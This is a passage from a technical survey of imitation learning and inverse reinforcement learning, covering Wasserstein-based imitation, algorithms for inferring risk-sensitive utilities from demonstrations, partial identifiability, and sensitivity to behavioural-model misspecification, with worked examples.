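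The bound can be loose because the algorithm can't look ahead. Suppose the demonstrated states are 0 and 3, and the agent visits 2 and then 6. The greedy plan matches 2 to 3 and is left with matching 6 to 0, for a total distance of 7. Matching 2 to 0 and 6 to 3 would have cost 5. (Dadashi and colleagues have an example with three states and the same totals.)

A further gap arises when the expert randomises. If half the demonstrations take the left road and half take the right, no single episode resembles the combined data, so even a perfect imitator has a positive cost. An imitator that always goes left can have the same cost as one that chooses each road half the time, although only the second matches the expert's occupancy measure.

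The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. With a single demonstration, thinned to one in every 20 steps, the humanoid averaged more than 7,000 points, which means it ran. Earlier work had counted 5,000 as success, but the humanoid can reach that score by standing. Dadashi and colleagues also computed the Wasserstein distance to the demonstrations at the end of episodes. The method's distance was smaller than an adversarial competitor's on four of the six tasks, about the same on one and larger on one.

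### Does a smooth reward help in practice?

In 2020, Blondé and colleagues studied GAIL agents that reuse old experience to reduce practice time. Without a gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization, which rescales each layer of the network to limit how much it can stretch its input, helped only a little. With the penalty, the agents came close to the expert on nearly every task. But agents that learned only from fresh experience also reached peak performance without the penalty, and on two tasks they reached it sooner than with the penalty.

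They argue that sharp peaks in the learned reward produce sharp peaks in the estimated values, which then mislead the policy. This concerns the stability of training and isn't evidence for a guarantee over Lipschitz rewards, since they used GAIL's ordinary classifier and not a Wasserstein critic. They also report that in a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, standard regularisers such as dropout often worked about as well.

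*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) builds a critic from two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to match its outputs on the expert's data and to differ from them on the agent's. The mismatch h(x) between their outputs is therefore small for expert-like behaviour, and the reward is exp(−h(x)).

If h could be any 1-Lipschitz function, training it would amount to computing the Wasserstein distance. In practice they only keep its Lipschitz constant "close enough to 1". By their formula, two networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and a 1-Lipschitz loss guarantee only a constant of at most 2, and the loss they needed for the humanoid can have a larger constant than that.

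They prove that for one fixed Λ-Lipschitz h and n independent samples from each side, the estimated gap is off by ε or more with probability at most

exp(−ε²n/(Λ²D²)),

where D is the largest distance between two points. (A bound on errors in both directions needs a factor of 2 in front.) For Λ = D = 1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 369 samples are enough in any number of dimensions.

But the bound doesn't apply here, because the algorithm chooses h after seeing the samples. Suppose the expert and the agent behave identically and their data are spread evenly over the ten-dimensional cube, so the true distance is 0. By the volume argument, the expected distance between two samples of 369 points each is at least 0.129. The best 1-Lipschitz h for those samples therefore shows an average gap of more than 0.1, even though the true gap is 0.

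Noise-Guided Transport reached expert performance across the tasks tested, and the humanoid learned to walk from as few as 20 recorded transitions, even without the expert's actions. A standard Wasserstein critic did worse, although it has the same objective in theory. Blondé and colleagues conclude that either the distance doesn't fully explain performance or it is hard to estimate well. The scores measure only one reward per task, so they don't contradict the slow rates for the worst Lipschitz reward.

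### Replacing the Lipschitz class with weighted sums

Some authors keep the Wasserstein objective but search a much smaller class of rewards. Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, consider planning problems such as arranging work shifts, where a planner weighs holiday requests against an even workload and staff training. Each possible plan has a vector of scores a, and the expert picks the plan with the highest φ₀ · a for unknown weights φ₀. The learner looks for weights φ that minimise

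F(φ) = average over the examples of [φ · a(φ) − φ · a_E],

where a(φ) is the best plan under φ and a_E is the expert's plan. The algorithm repeatedly lowers the weight of any score on which its own plans exceed the expert's.

A companion paper proves that F gets arbitrarily close to its minimum of zero. Kitaoka and Eto add that if F is below ε on N examples, then on each example the learner's plan beats the expert's by less than εN under the learned weights. If the average difference between the two sets of plans is exactly zero, and ties always go the same way, all the plans coincide. (The permitted weights must exclude zero, since φ = 0 makes F zero for any demonstrations.)

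But a small F doesn't imply that the learner's plans are good by the expert's standards. Suppose there are two plans, with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The expert chooses the first plan, which is worth 0.6 to the expert. A learner with weights 0.499 and 0.501 has F = 0.002 but chooses the second, which is worth only 0.4 to the expert.

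## Inferring which utilities fit the demonstrations

An imitator that matches the expert's returns needs demonstrations from the environment it will act in. Suppose the coin on the risky route starts landing heads 60% of the time. The old demonstrations show only trips on the safe route, so an imitator that copies them keeps taking it. That suits an expert with the concave utility, but a risk-neutral expert would switch. The learner needs to know something about the utility itself to predict the expert's choice, or to act for the expert in an environment without demonstrations.

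For a known reward, Lazzati and Metelli built one algorithm that tests whether a given utility fits the demonstrations and another that finds one that does. They don't promise to recover the expert's true utility, because many utilities usually fit the same demonstrations.

### Scoring a utility

Both algorithms rely on a number that measures how badly a utility U explains the expert's behaviour, its incompatibility score:

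C(U) = max_π J_U(π) − J_U(π_E).

This is the expected utility the expert would give up if U were the true utility. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when U is compatible with the expert. In the original two-route problem, the best achievable value is the larger of U(5) and 5, so the score is 5 − U(5) if U(5) is below 5, and zero otherwise. The linear and concave utilities score 0, while the convex utility G²/10 scores 2.5.

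If the same expert has given demonstrations in m environments, the scores add up. For a threshold Δ ≥ 0, let

𝒰_Δ = {U : C₁(U) + … + C_m(U) ≤ Δ}.

When Δ = 0, this is the set of utilities compatible with all the demonstrations. A positive Δ allows for estimation errors and for an expert who is only nearly optimal.

The score is convex in U because it is a maximum of linear functions minus another linear function. So if two utilities belong to 𝒰_Δ, any weighted average of them does too.

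### CATY-UL: testing a given utility

CATY-UL takes a utility U and a threshold Δ and decides whether U belongs to 𝒰_Δ. It needs estimates of the transition probabilities, which the learner gets by sampling next states equally often for every combination of state, action and step. This requires a simulator that can start anywhere. In each environment, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It adds up the rewards in each demonstration and spreads the return over the two nearest points of a grid with spacing θ. With θ = 0.5, a return of 5.1 counts 80% towards 5 and 20% towards 5.5.
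2. It averages U over the resulting distribution, which gives an estimate of the expert's expected utility.
3. It rounds the rewards to the grid and computes the best achievable expected utility in the estimated environment, working backwards from the last step over all pairs of state and running total.
4. It subtracts the expert's value from the best value to get the score.

CATY-UL accepts U if the scores from all environments add up to at most Δ.

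Δ = 0 is too strict in practice. In the two-route problem, if the coin lands heads in 52% of the samples, the risky route's estimated value under the linear utility is 5.2. The estimated score is then 0.2, so CATY-UL rejects the linear utility even though its true score is zero.

Theorem 5.1 allows for such errors. For a class of L-Lipschitz utilities, with probability at least 1 − δ, CATY-UL accepts every utility in the class whose total score is at most Δ − ε and rejects every one whose score is above Δ + ε. Between these limits, it may accept or reject. The table gives the amounts of data required per environment, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

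| | One utility | All L-Lipschitz utilities at once |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | m²H²/ε² | m⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ |
| Sampled transitions | m²SAH⁴/ε² | m²S²AH⁵/ε² |

For one environment with H = 10, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the values in the first row are 400 and 640,000. Sampled transitions come from a simulator and are usually easier to obtain than demonstrations, so the increase in the first row is more worrying.

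### Where the fourth power comes from

The extra factor in the number of demonstrations is, up to a constant, the number of grid points, d. The proof treats a utility as a list of its values at these points. Lemma E.4 bounds the estimation error for every list of d numbers between 0 and H, including lists that jump up and down from one grid point to the next, which no increasing utility does. The largest error over these lists is H times the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions on the grid. Estimating a distribution on d points in total variation takes a number of samples proportional to d.

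Lemma E.1 bounds the Wasserstein distance between a return distribution and its version on the grid by √(2Hθ). Because of the square root, θ has to shrink in proportion to ε² to keep the error in utility below a fixed fraction of ε, which makes d very large. In the example, the theorem sets θ to 1/11,520, so the grid has 115,201 points.

Both lemmas can be improved, using arguments that aren't in the paper. Spreading a return over its two neighbouring grid points moves probability by at most θ/2 on average, so if the grid ends exactly at H, the Wasserstein distance in Lemma E.1 is at most θ/2. With θ = 1/11,520 that is 0.00004, compared with the lemma's bound of 0.04. Rounding rewards during planning then becomes the larger error, and a spacing of 1/126 keeps the two errors together within the third of ε allotted to them in the proof. That grid has 1,261 points, and planning on it is about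 90 times faster than with the original spacing.

The bound on the cumulative distribution function makes a bigger difference. Averaging U over the spread-out returns is the same as averaging a version of U with straight lines between the grid points. This version is still increasing and still runs from 0 to H, so the bound covers all these utilities at once, however many grid points there are. With the proof's own division of the permitted error and failure probability, it gives 7,888 demonstrations. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality for all lists of numbers on the original grid gives about 144 million. (It is enough to check the 2^115,201 lists that contain only zeros and tens, because the error is linear in the list.)

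The number of sampled transitions is a separate matter, and this argument doesn't reduce it.

### TRACTOR-UL: finding a utility that fits

Someone with no candidate utilities to test can use TRACTOR-UL, which searches for a utility with a low total score. It starts from any increasing L-Lipschitz function on the grid and improves it by gradient steps.

The gradient has a simple form. Expected utility is the sum of U(g)·η_π(g) over the returns g, so raising U(g) by a small amount raises a policy's expected utility by η_π(g) times that amount. Let η_* be the return distribution of a policy that is optimal under the current U, and η_E the expert's. In one environment, the gradient of the score is

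η_* − η_E,

with one entry per grid point. The optimal policy changes as U changes, but this doesn't spoil the argument. If V is any other utility, the old optimal policy is still available under V, and therefore

C(V) ≥ C(U) + Σ_g [V(g) − U(g)] · [η_*(g) − η_E(g)].

An inequality of this kind is all that gradient methods for convex functions need. With several environments, the differences add up.

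Each round of TRACTOR-UL plans an optimal policy for the current U, simulates it K times in the estimated environment to get its return distribution η_*, and subtracts α(η_* − η_E) from U, where α is the step size. This raises the utility of returns that the expert gets more often than the planned policy, and lowers the utility of returns that the planned policy gets more often. The result may no longer be increasing or L-Lipschitz, so the algorithm replaces it with the closest function on the grid that is both, with the endpoint values fixed at 0 and H. After T rounds, it outputs the average of the utilities it used.

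In the two-route problem with L = 2, only the returns 0, 5 and 10 occur, so U(5) is the only unknown. Suppose the search starts from the convex utility, with U(5) = 2.5, and α = 1. The risky route is optimal, so η_* − η_E is ½ at 0, −1 at 5 and ½ at 10. The step raises U(5) to 3.5, and the projection resets the endpoints. Two more rounds bring U(5) to 5.5. The safe route is now optimal, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. The average of U(5) over the rounds rises more slowly and reaches 5 after twelve rounds. A search that starts from the concave utility never moves and returns U(5) = 7.5. Both answers fit the demonstrations, but if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the expert would switch routes under the first and not under the second.

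Theorem 5.2 assumes that the expert's true utility is increasing and L-Lipschitz, and that the learner can compute the projection exactly. Given as much data as CATY-UL needs for the whole class, and suitable settings for the grid, K, α and the starting point,

T of order m⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴

rounds are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every increasing L-Lipschitz utility that agrees with the output on the grid then has a total score of at most ε. (The class includes functions with flat stretches, because the projection needs a closed set.) The number of rounds is proportional to the number of grid points, so the coarser grid from the previous argument would reduce it to order m³H⁴L/ε³.

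The projection also needs far fewer constraints than Lazzati and Metelli use. They impose the Lipschitz condition on every pair of grid points, which means about 6.6 billion constraints on a grid of 115,201 points. But if U rises by between 0 and Lθ from each point to the next, the condition holds for all other pairs, so 230,400 constraints are enough.

### Fitting a utility to a person

Lazzati and Metelli asked their 15 participants 33 questions about a five-move game with four levels. A player starts at the medium level and can make three kinds of move. Staying put pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. A greedy move pays twice as much, but has a 1 in 5 chance of dropping the player one level. A climbing move pays nothing and has a 1 in 3 chance of raising the player one level.

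For example, with two moves left at the second-highest level, two greedy moves pay €400 with probability 80% and €260 otherwise, an average of €372. Climbing first and then making a greedy move pays €1,000 with probability one third and €200 otherwise, an average of €467. A risk-neutral player therefore climbs first, but a cautious player may well not.

Each question specified the level, the move number and the money already won. For amounts they hadn't asked about, Lazzati and Metelli used the participant's answer for the nearest amount. They also assumed that everyone climbs from the lowest level and is greedy on the last move. Ten of the 15 participants gave history-dependent answers.

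They then ran TRACTOR-UL on the answers of one arbitrarily chosen participant for 70 rounds with L = 10. They tried step sizes from 0.01 to 10,000, and the best was 100, which is surprisingly large. With step sizes below 5, the projection undid most of each step. The utility hardly changed, so the optimal policy and the gradient stayed the same. Different starting utilities led to curves of similar shape at different heights, as one would expect when many utilities fit.

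In simulated problems, adding environments increased the number of rounds needed, while adding states and actions only made each round slower. Both results agree with the theorem. With several environments, the best step size could be much smaller than 100. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that fewer utilities then fit the demonstrations, so the search has to be more precise.

A low score is weak evidence that a participant maximises expected utility. After rescaling, €1,000 counts as 1 and returns could in principle go up to 5, but nobody can win more than €3,000 in this game. The class that TRACTOR-UL searches includes a utility that is 0 up to a return of 4.5 and then rises with slope 10 to reach 5 at a return of 5. It gives every possible outcome of the game a utility of 0, so every set of answers is optimal under it. This example, which isn't in the paper, plays the same role as the zero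 reward in inverse reinforcement learning. Fixing the upper endpoint at the largest return that can occur would exclude it, but a better test of the model is whether a utility fitted to one game predicts the same person's choices in another.

### Enough environments to determine the utility

Observing the expert in more environments can remove the ambiguity. By Proposition 4.5, only one utility is compatible with the demonstrations if the learner sees all the deterministic optimal policies for every combination of transition probabilities and reward, and there are at least three states, two actions and two steps.

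The proof uses the standard gamble, a classic way of measuring utilities. The expert chooses between a sure return x and a gamble that returns b with probability q and a lower amount a otherwise. When q is small the expert takes the sure return, and when q is large the expert gambles. At some q in between, both choices are optimal, and there

U(x) = q·U(b) + (1 − q)·U(a).

If a = 0 and b = H, the right-hand side is qH, and one gamble is enough to measure U(x). This is possible in the two-route problem because the initial choice carries no reward. Varying the coin's probability of heads until the expert is indifferent reveals U(5). For the concave utility, the expert is indifferent at 75% heads.

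In the setting of the proposition, the reward for choosing the gamble comes before chance decides its outcome, so it is part of both a and b. They can therefore differ by at most H − 1. Lazzati and Metelli get around this by first measuring U(1) with three overlapping gambles. The expert's points of indifference q₁, q₂ and q₃ give the equations

U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1),
U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5),
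U(0.5) = q₃U(1).

These are three linear equations in three unknowns. For the concave utility with H = 10, the indifference points are about 0.108, 0.514 and 0.513, and solving the equations gives the correct value, U(1) = 1.9. A gamble between 1 and H then measures the utility of any return above 1, and a gamble between 0 and 1 measures the utility of any return below 1.

The learner does not need to see every optimal policy to infer the utility. An expert who shows only one choice per environment still switches from the sure return to the gamble at the indifference point, and the learner can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In the two-route problem, ten choices with coins chosen this way determine U(5) to within 0.01.

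The more serious obstacle is that someone must be able to choose the environments, and demonstrations usually come from wherever the expert works. The argument also requires an expert whose choices are perfectly consistent. Lazzati and Metelli mention a 2023 method by Cheng and colleagues that designs new environments to reduce the ambiguity, for experts who care about CVaR rather than expected utility.

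### Choosing among the utilities that remain

When no more demonstrations are available, the learner needs a rule for acting on a set of compatible objectives. Most research on such rules concerns unknown rewards, but the rules carry over to utilities. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2026) sort existing methods by whether they work well in the best case, in the worst case or on average. Best-case methods pick any compatible objective and plan with it. TRACTOR-UL followed by planning would be one such method.

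In the two-route problem with L = 2, the compatible utilities have U(5) anywhere between 5 and 10. Now let the coin land heads 60% of the time, so that the risky route is worth 6. The table applies the three rules to this case. Losses are relative to the better route, and the average assumes that all values of U(5) from 5 to 10 are equally likely. (The calculation isn't taken from the papers.)

| Rule | Policy | Worst loss | Average loss |
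|---|---|---|---|
| Any compatible utility, here the linear one | risky route | 4 | 1.6 |
| Average of the compatible utilities | safe route | 1 | 0.1 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | risky route 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Picking an arbitrary utility can be costly, while the other two rules differ less.

The result also depends on L. With L = 1.2, U(5) can't exceed 6, so no compatible utility prefers the safe route and all three rules allow the risky one. A learner can leave the choice of L to whoever relies on the guarantee when it matches returns, but not when it acts in a new environment, where L affects which policy it should choose.

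The average rule needs a prior over objectives. When the reward is unknown, a common choice is to draw each state–action pair's reward uniformly between −1 and 1, independently of the others. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral prior favours some policies over others. In a small example that is not from the paper, one road leads straight to the destination, and another leads to a junction where the driver picks one of two lanes. If all four rewards are uniform and independent, the road with the junction is better with probability 64%, because the driver can take the better of the two lanes. Under this prior, a driver is therefore more likely to prefer the road with more options, before any trips are observed.

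Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube of possible rewards with a differently shaped set in which every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. The reward centroid is the average reward over the part of this set that fits the demonstrations. Expected return is linear in the reward, so planning with the centroid minimises the average loss. They derive a closed-form expression for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone. This approach assumes that all policies are equally likely, but real drivers may not be spread evenly over them.

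The worst-case rule avoids a prior. In its general form, due to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the learner chooses the output x that minimises

max_r loss(r, x),

where r ranges over all rewards that fit the available feedback. They call the value of this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. In the table it is 0.8. If it is too large, no choice of x is safe in the worst case, and the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

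Finding the best worst-case policy for a new environment is computationally hard in general, because finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function. The Rob-ReL algorithm has an easier task. It estimates how much better one given policy is than another in the expert's view. The difference in expected return is linear in the reward, so the learner only has to find the smallest and largest differences, m and M, over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Both are convex optimisation problems. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2. The same approach would work for utilities. With the biased coin, the advantage of the safe route is U(5) − 6, which lies between −1 and 4, so the estimate is 1.5 with an error of at most 2.5.

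In a simulated test, Alice had hidden preferences over three kinds of object on a road, and the learner had six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration and comparisons between trajectories. Rob-ReL found that Alice's preference for one policy over another lay between −0.62 and 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which policy she preferred. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. An estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could have been off by as much as 1.64.

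Theorem 5.3 guarantees that Rob-ReL's error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, with on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) demonstrations. Here ξ is a margin by which at least one reward must satisfy all the constraints. For demonstrations, the constraint is that the expert's incompatibility score under the reward is at most a tolerance t. Scores are never negative, so ξ can't exceed t, and the theorem doesn't apply when the learner assumes the expert is exactly optimal (t = 0). Allowing a small positive t solves this, but halving t can quadruple the required number of demonstrations.

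If the environment hasn't changed, the expert's policy is optimal under every compatible objective, so the uninformativeness is zero and the worst-case rule reduces to imitation.

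## Checking a guarantee before relying on it

Before relying on an imitator, it makes sense to add up the errors its guarantee allows, then test it on new episodes. Suppose a user runs RS-KT with H = 10 to imitate an expert whose utility is 2-Lipschitz. The user will accept a loss of 2 in expected utility and a 5% risk of an unlucky dataset (δ = 0.05). Dividing the loss by L = 2 gives an allowed Wasserstein distance of 1 between the expert's returns and the imitator's.

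By the shorter of the two proofs for RS-KT, the distance is at most Hθ + 2w, where θ is the grid spacing and w is the error in the recorded return distribution. With θ = 0.02, rounding uses up 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for 2w, so w can be 0.4. Since w is at most H times the largest error in the cumulative distribution function, that error can be 0.04. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives

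N = ln(2/0.05)/(2 · 0.04²) ≈ 1,152.8,

so 1,153 demonstrations are enough. A finer grid leaves more room for sampling error but makes the linear program larger.

| Grid spacing θ | Used by rounding | Left for sampling | Demonstrations | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,952 | 201 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1,153 | 501 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 911 | 1,001 |

If the solver stops 0.05 above the minimum, that gap also counts toward the allowed error, and the middle row needs 1,312 demonstrations. A loss of 2 is also rather large to allow, at a fifth of the range of a utility that runs from 0 to 10. Halving both the loss and θ raises the requirement to 4,612 demonstrations.

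The linear program provides a check that takes no extra computation and isn't in the paper. Whatever the expert does, some policy that tracks the running total has the same distribution of rounded returns as the expert. With 95% probability, this distribution is within 0.4 of the record, so the smallest distance the program finds should be at most 0.4. A larger value means the dataset is unlucky or an assumption is false. For example, suppose the expert always takes the risky route and 60% of the recorded returns are 10, but the planner assumes a fair coin. Then no mixture of the two routes comes closer to the record than a distance of 1.

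### Testing on new episodes

A more direct test is to run the imitator for n episodes in the real environment and compare its returns with those of n new expert episodes. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the two samples. Applying the same inequality to each sample, with half of the failure probability each, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the true distance is at most

D + 2H · √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

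The second term is the confidence margin. For H = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.94 with 1,000 episodes each and about 0.30 with 10,000 each.

With 1,000 episodes each, the imitator passes only if D is at most 0.06. If the expert always takes the risky route, even a perfect copy's sample would differ from the expert's by about 0.18 on average, so it would pass less than a quarter of the time. A failure may therefore only mean there is too little data. With 10,000 episodes each, D can be as large as 0.70, and a perfect copy almost always passes. Imitator episodes are often easier to collect than expert ones, and 1,000 expert episodes with 100,000 imitator episodes give a margin of 0.51.

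The expert episodes needn't be new, because the bound on the training record's error holds for whichever policy the learner computes from it, as long as the reward was fixed beforehand. But new demonstrations, preferably from other days, also test whether the expert has changed and whether the original demonstrations were representative.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) also bounds the whole cumulative distribution function of a learned policy's performance from a few runs. It criticises earlier methods for bounding only single quantities, such as the mean or the CVaR, and for sometimes needing more runs than necessary. A claim about how well the policy imitates the expert requires such a bound for the expert too.

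### When an assumption is false

Comparing returns cannot show that L is too low. If the distance is 1 and the right value of L is 10 instead of 2, the bound on the loss is 10, the whole range of the utility. For a threshold utility there is no such bound. The only way to check L is to learn more about the expert's preferences, for instance by offering the expert choices between sure returns and gambles. These questions should focus on returns where the two cumulative distribution functions differ, because the slope of U elsewhere doesn't affect the loss.

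A wrong reward function is also hard to notice. If every reward is off by at most b, every return is off by at most Hb, and the true distance between expert and imitator can exceed the measured one by up to 2Hb. With b = 0.05 this is 1, which doubles the distance the budget allowed. The test on new episodes can still succeed because it uses the same wrong reward for both sides, and the check on the linear program can succeed too. It helps to compare something other than returns, such as how often each car drives past the school, or to let the expert judge whole episodes without seeing their computed returns.

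Errors in the transition probabilities are easier to detect. Suppose each next-state distribution in RS-KT's model is within η of the true one in total variation. One can pair planned episodes with real ones so that they separate with probability at most η after each step. Separating after step h changes the return by at most H − h, so the imitator's real returns are within

η · H(H − 1)/2

of its planned returns in Wasserstein distance. That is 0.45 for η = 0.01. The new episodes reveal such an error if they take place in the real environment, but a simulator built from the same estimates would reproduce it.

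If the environment changes after the demonstrations, the imitator may still match them even though the expert would now choose differently, as with the biased coin. Only new demonstrations could reveal that the expert's choices had changed.

The budget also requires the demonstrations to be independent. Suppose the 1,153 trips come from about 115 days, ten trips a day, and traffic gives all the trips on one day the same return. Then there are only about 115 independent observations, and the bound on the distance rises from 1 to 2.7. Test trips from the same days could hide the problem. If daily averages vary more than they would with independent trips, that is a sign of dependence, and one should count days instead of trips as observations.

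If the distance on new episodes stops falling as demonstrations accumulate, the imitator's policy may be memoryless or the grid may be too coarse. Reducing θ helps only if the grid is too coarse. The imitator needs memory if the expert's choices in the same state and at the same step differ by more than chance after different running totals.

### Careless experts

Lazzati and Metelli prove their guarantees for RS-BC and RS-KT for any expert policy, even a careless, inconsistent or irrational one. But the guarantees establish only parity with the expert.

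Inferring a utility requires an assumption about how well the expert chooses, and getting that assumption slightly wrong can matter a lot. Suppose an expert with the concave utility, for whom the safe route is worth 7.5 and the risky one 5, takes the risky route by mistake once in 100 trips. A perfect imitator makes this mistake equally often, so both have an expected utility of 7.475. But a learner that assumes the expert is exactly optimal must infer that both routes are optimal, so that U(5) = 5. If the coin later lands heads 60% of the time, this learner takes the risky route and loses 1.5 in expected utility.

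Allowing a small incompatibility score avoids the mistake if the tolerance is large enough. With a tolerance of 0.05, every value of U(5) from 4.95 to 10 fits. A tolerance of 0.01 rules out values above 6, including the true one, and the learner gets no warning because other utilities still fit.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly study how to infer what someone wants, rather than how to imitate them. This inference requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. They argue that outside very narrow domains, the model will always be partly wrong. For example, most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a risk-neutral agent, but people often aren't risk-neutral.

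### Small errors in the behavioural model

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error that a slightly wrong model can cause in the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards have distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

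One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Theorem 3 implies that for this and every other continuous model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of 1.

For example, let β = 1 and suppose turning left is worth 0.01 more than turning right. The agent then turns left 50.25% of the time. If we observe a share of 49.75% instead, we infer the opposite preference. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because one can add a large reward without changing the ranking of policies.

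This example is less alarming than the theorem sounds, because the agent only slightly prefers one direction to the other. The distance measures errors relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, however small that difference is. If a guarantee sets a fixed limit on the loss, reversing a preference worth 0.01 may be harmless, unless someone uses the inferred reward in an environment where that preference matters more.

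Theorem 4 shows that if an agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ₂ but the learner assumes a different factor γ₁, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however close the two factors are. Suppose a detour takes two steps, and we add γ₁x to the reward for the first step and subtract x from the reward for the second. Under γ₁ these changes cancel, so the learner can't detect them from behaviour. Under γ₂ they change the detour's value by (γ₁ − γ₂)x, which is 5 for factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and x = 500.

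Theorem 5 gives the same result for wrong transition probabilities. In an example on a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as rewards of −3, 9 and −3. But if the ground isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it. (The printed example has −1, 3 and −1, which average one third, so the two rewards agree only after rescaling.)

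Some errors are harmless. For example, a wrong β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies. In an earlier analysis, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that the assumption of exact optimality is highly sensitive to misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality is robust to at least moderate amounts. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors that shrank as the model improved.

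The theorems cover the worst case over a large class of rewards, and restricting the class may help. Utilities with a known reward are already restricted, since they must increase from 0 to H and so can't change sign. In the two-route problem, a learner that models the fair coin as landing heads 60% of the time infers that U(5) ≥ 6 when the expert takes the safe route. This wrongly excludes the linear utility, but the error in the lower bound is only proportional to the error in the probability. That suggests utilities are less fragile than rewards, though one example doesn't prove it.

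### Several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the behavioural model with a limit on each demonstrator's mistakes. The user declares that demonstrator k falls short of the optimum by at most ε_k. The method keeps every reward under which all these declarations are true, so each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues assume that the declarations don't exclude any reward they want to recover.

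Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state–action pairs. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if its ε is less than p/n, where p is the share of its time spent on pairs that nobody has visited before and n is the number of pairs already visited. If 100 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time on new ones, the guarantee requires ε to be below 0.002.

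The measure of success is how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the optimum under any remaining reward. By Theorem 3.6, this gap is at most the distance between some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and the truly optimal policy's occupancy measure, plus the mixture's average ε. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two measures. If the distance is 0.05 and the average ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.07.

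Theorem 3.7 doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Suppose that, under some wrong reward, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible value by more than δ. If demonstrator k does worse than that policy by more than ε_k − δ under the same reward, then the demonstrator's total shortfall exceeds δ + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k. That is above the declared limit, so the reward is ruled out. The theorem's conditions ensure that there is such a demonstrator for every such reward, so the gap is at most δ. This requires the declared limits to be nearly exact for the relevant demonstrators, which is hard to achieve without knowing the reward.

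As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a constant reward always fits, so Kim and colleagues select the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, using 100 trajectories per demonstrator and a declared limit of 0.1 for each. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the selected reward, averaged over 20 maps. The baseline, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fits one reward to all the demonstrations using a probabilistic model of behaviour.

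| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | Reward sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Reward sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator is good, but together they cover all the portals. The baseline learns almost nothing from them because it rewards what most demonstrators do.

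A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five demonstrators that could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The baseline averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. In both tests, the demonstrators were artificial and their mistakes followed a simple pattern. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

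### An expert who is still learning

A demonstrator may also improve during the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. A predictor sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them.

The first assumption is only that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that the viewer's total loss compared with always making the best choice is at most f(T) after T choices, where f(T)/T tends to zero. The predictor can assign a reward of 1 to the viewer's latest choice and 0 to everything else. Acting on this prediction repeats the viewer's choices one step late, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) = √T, this bound is 101 after 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

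Recovering the rewards themselves is impossible under this assumption. Someone who always picks thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally, and it is impossible to learn which from their choices, however many we observe. The predictor's total error can therefore grow in proportion to T.

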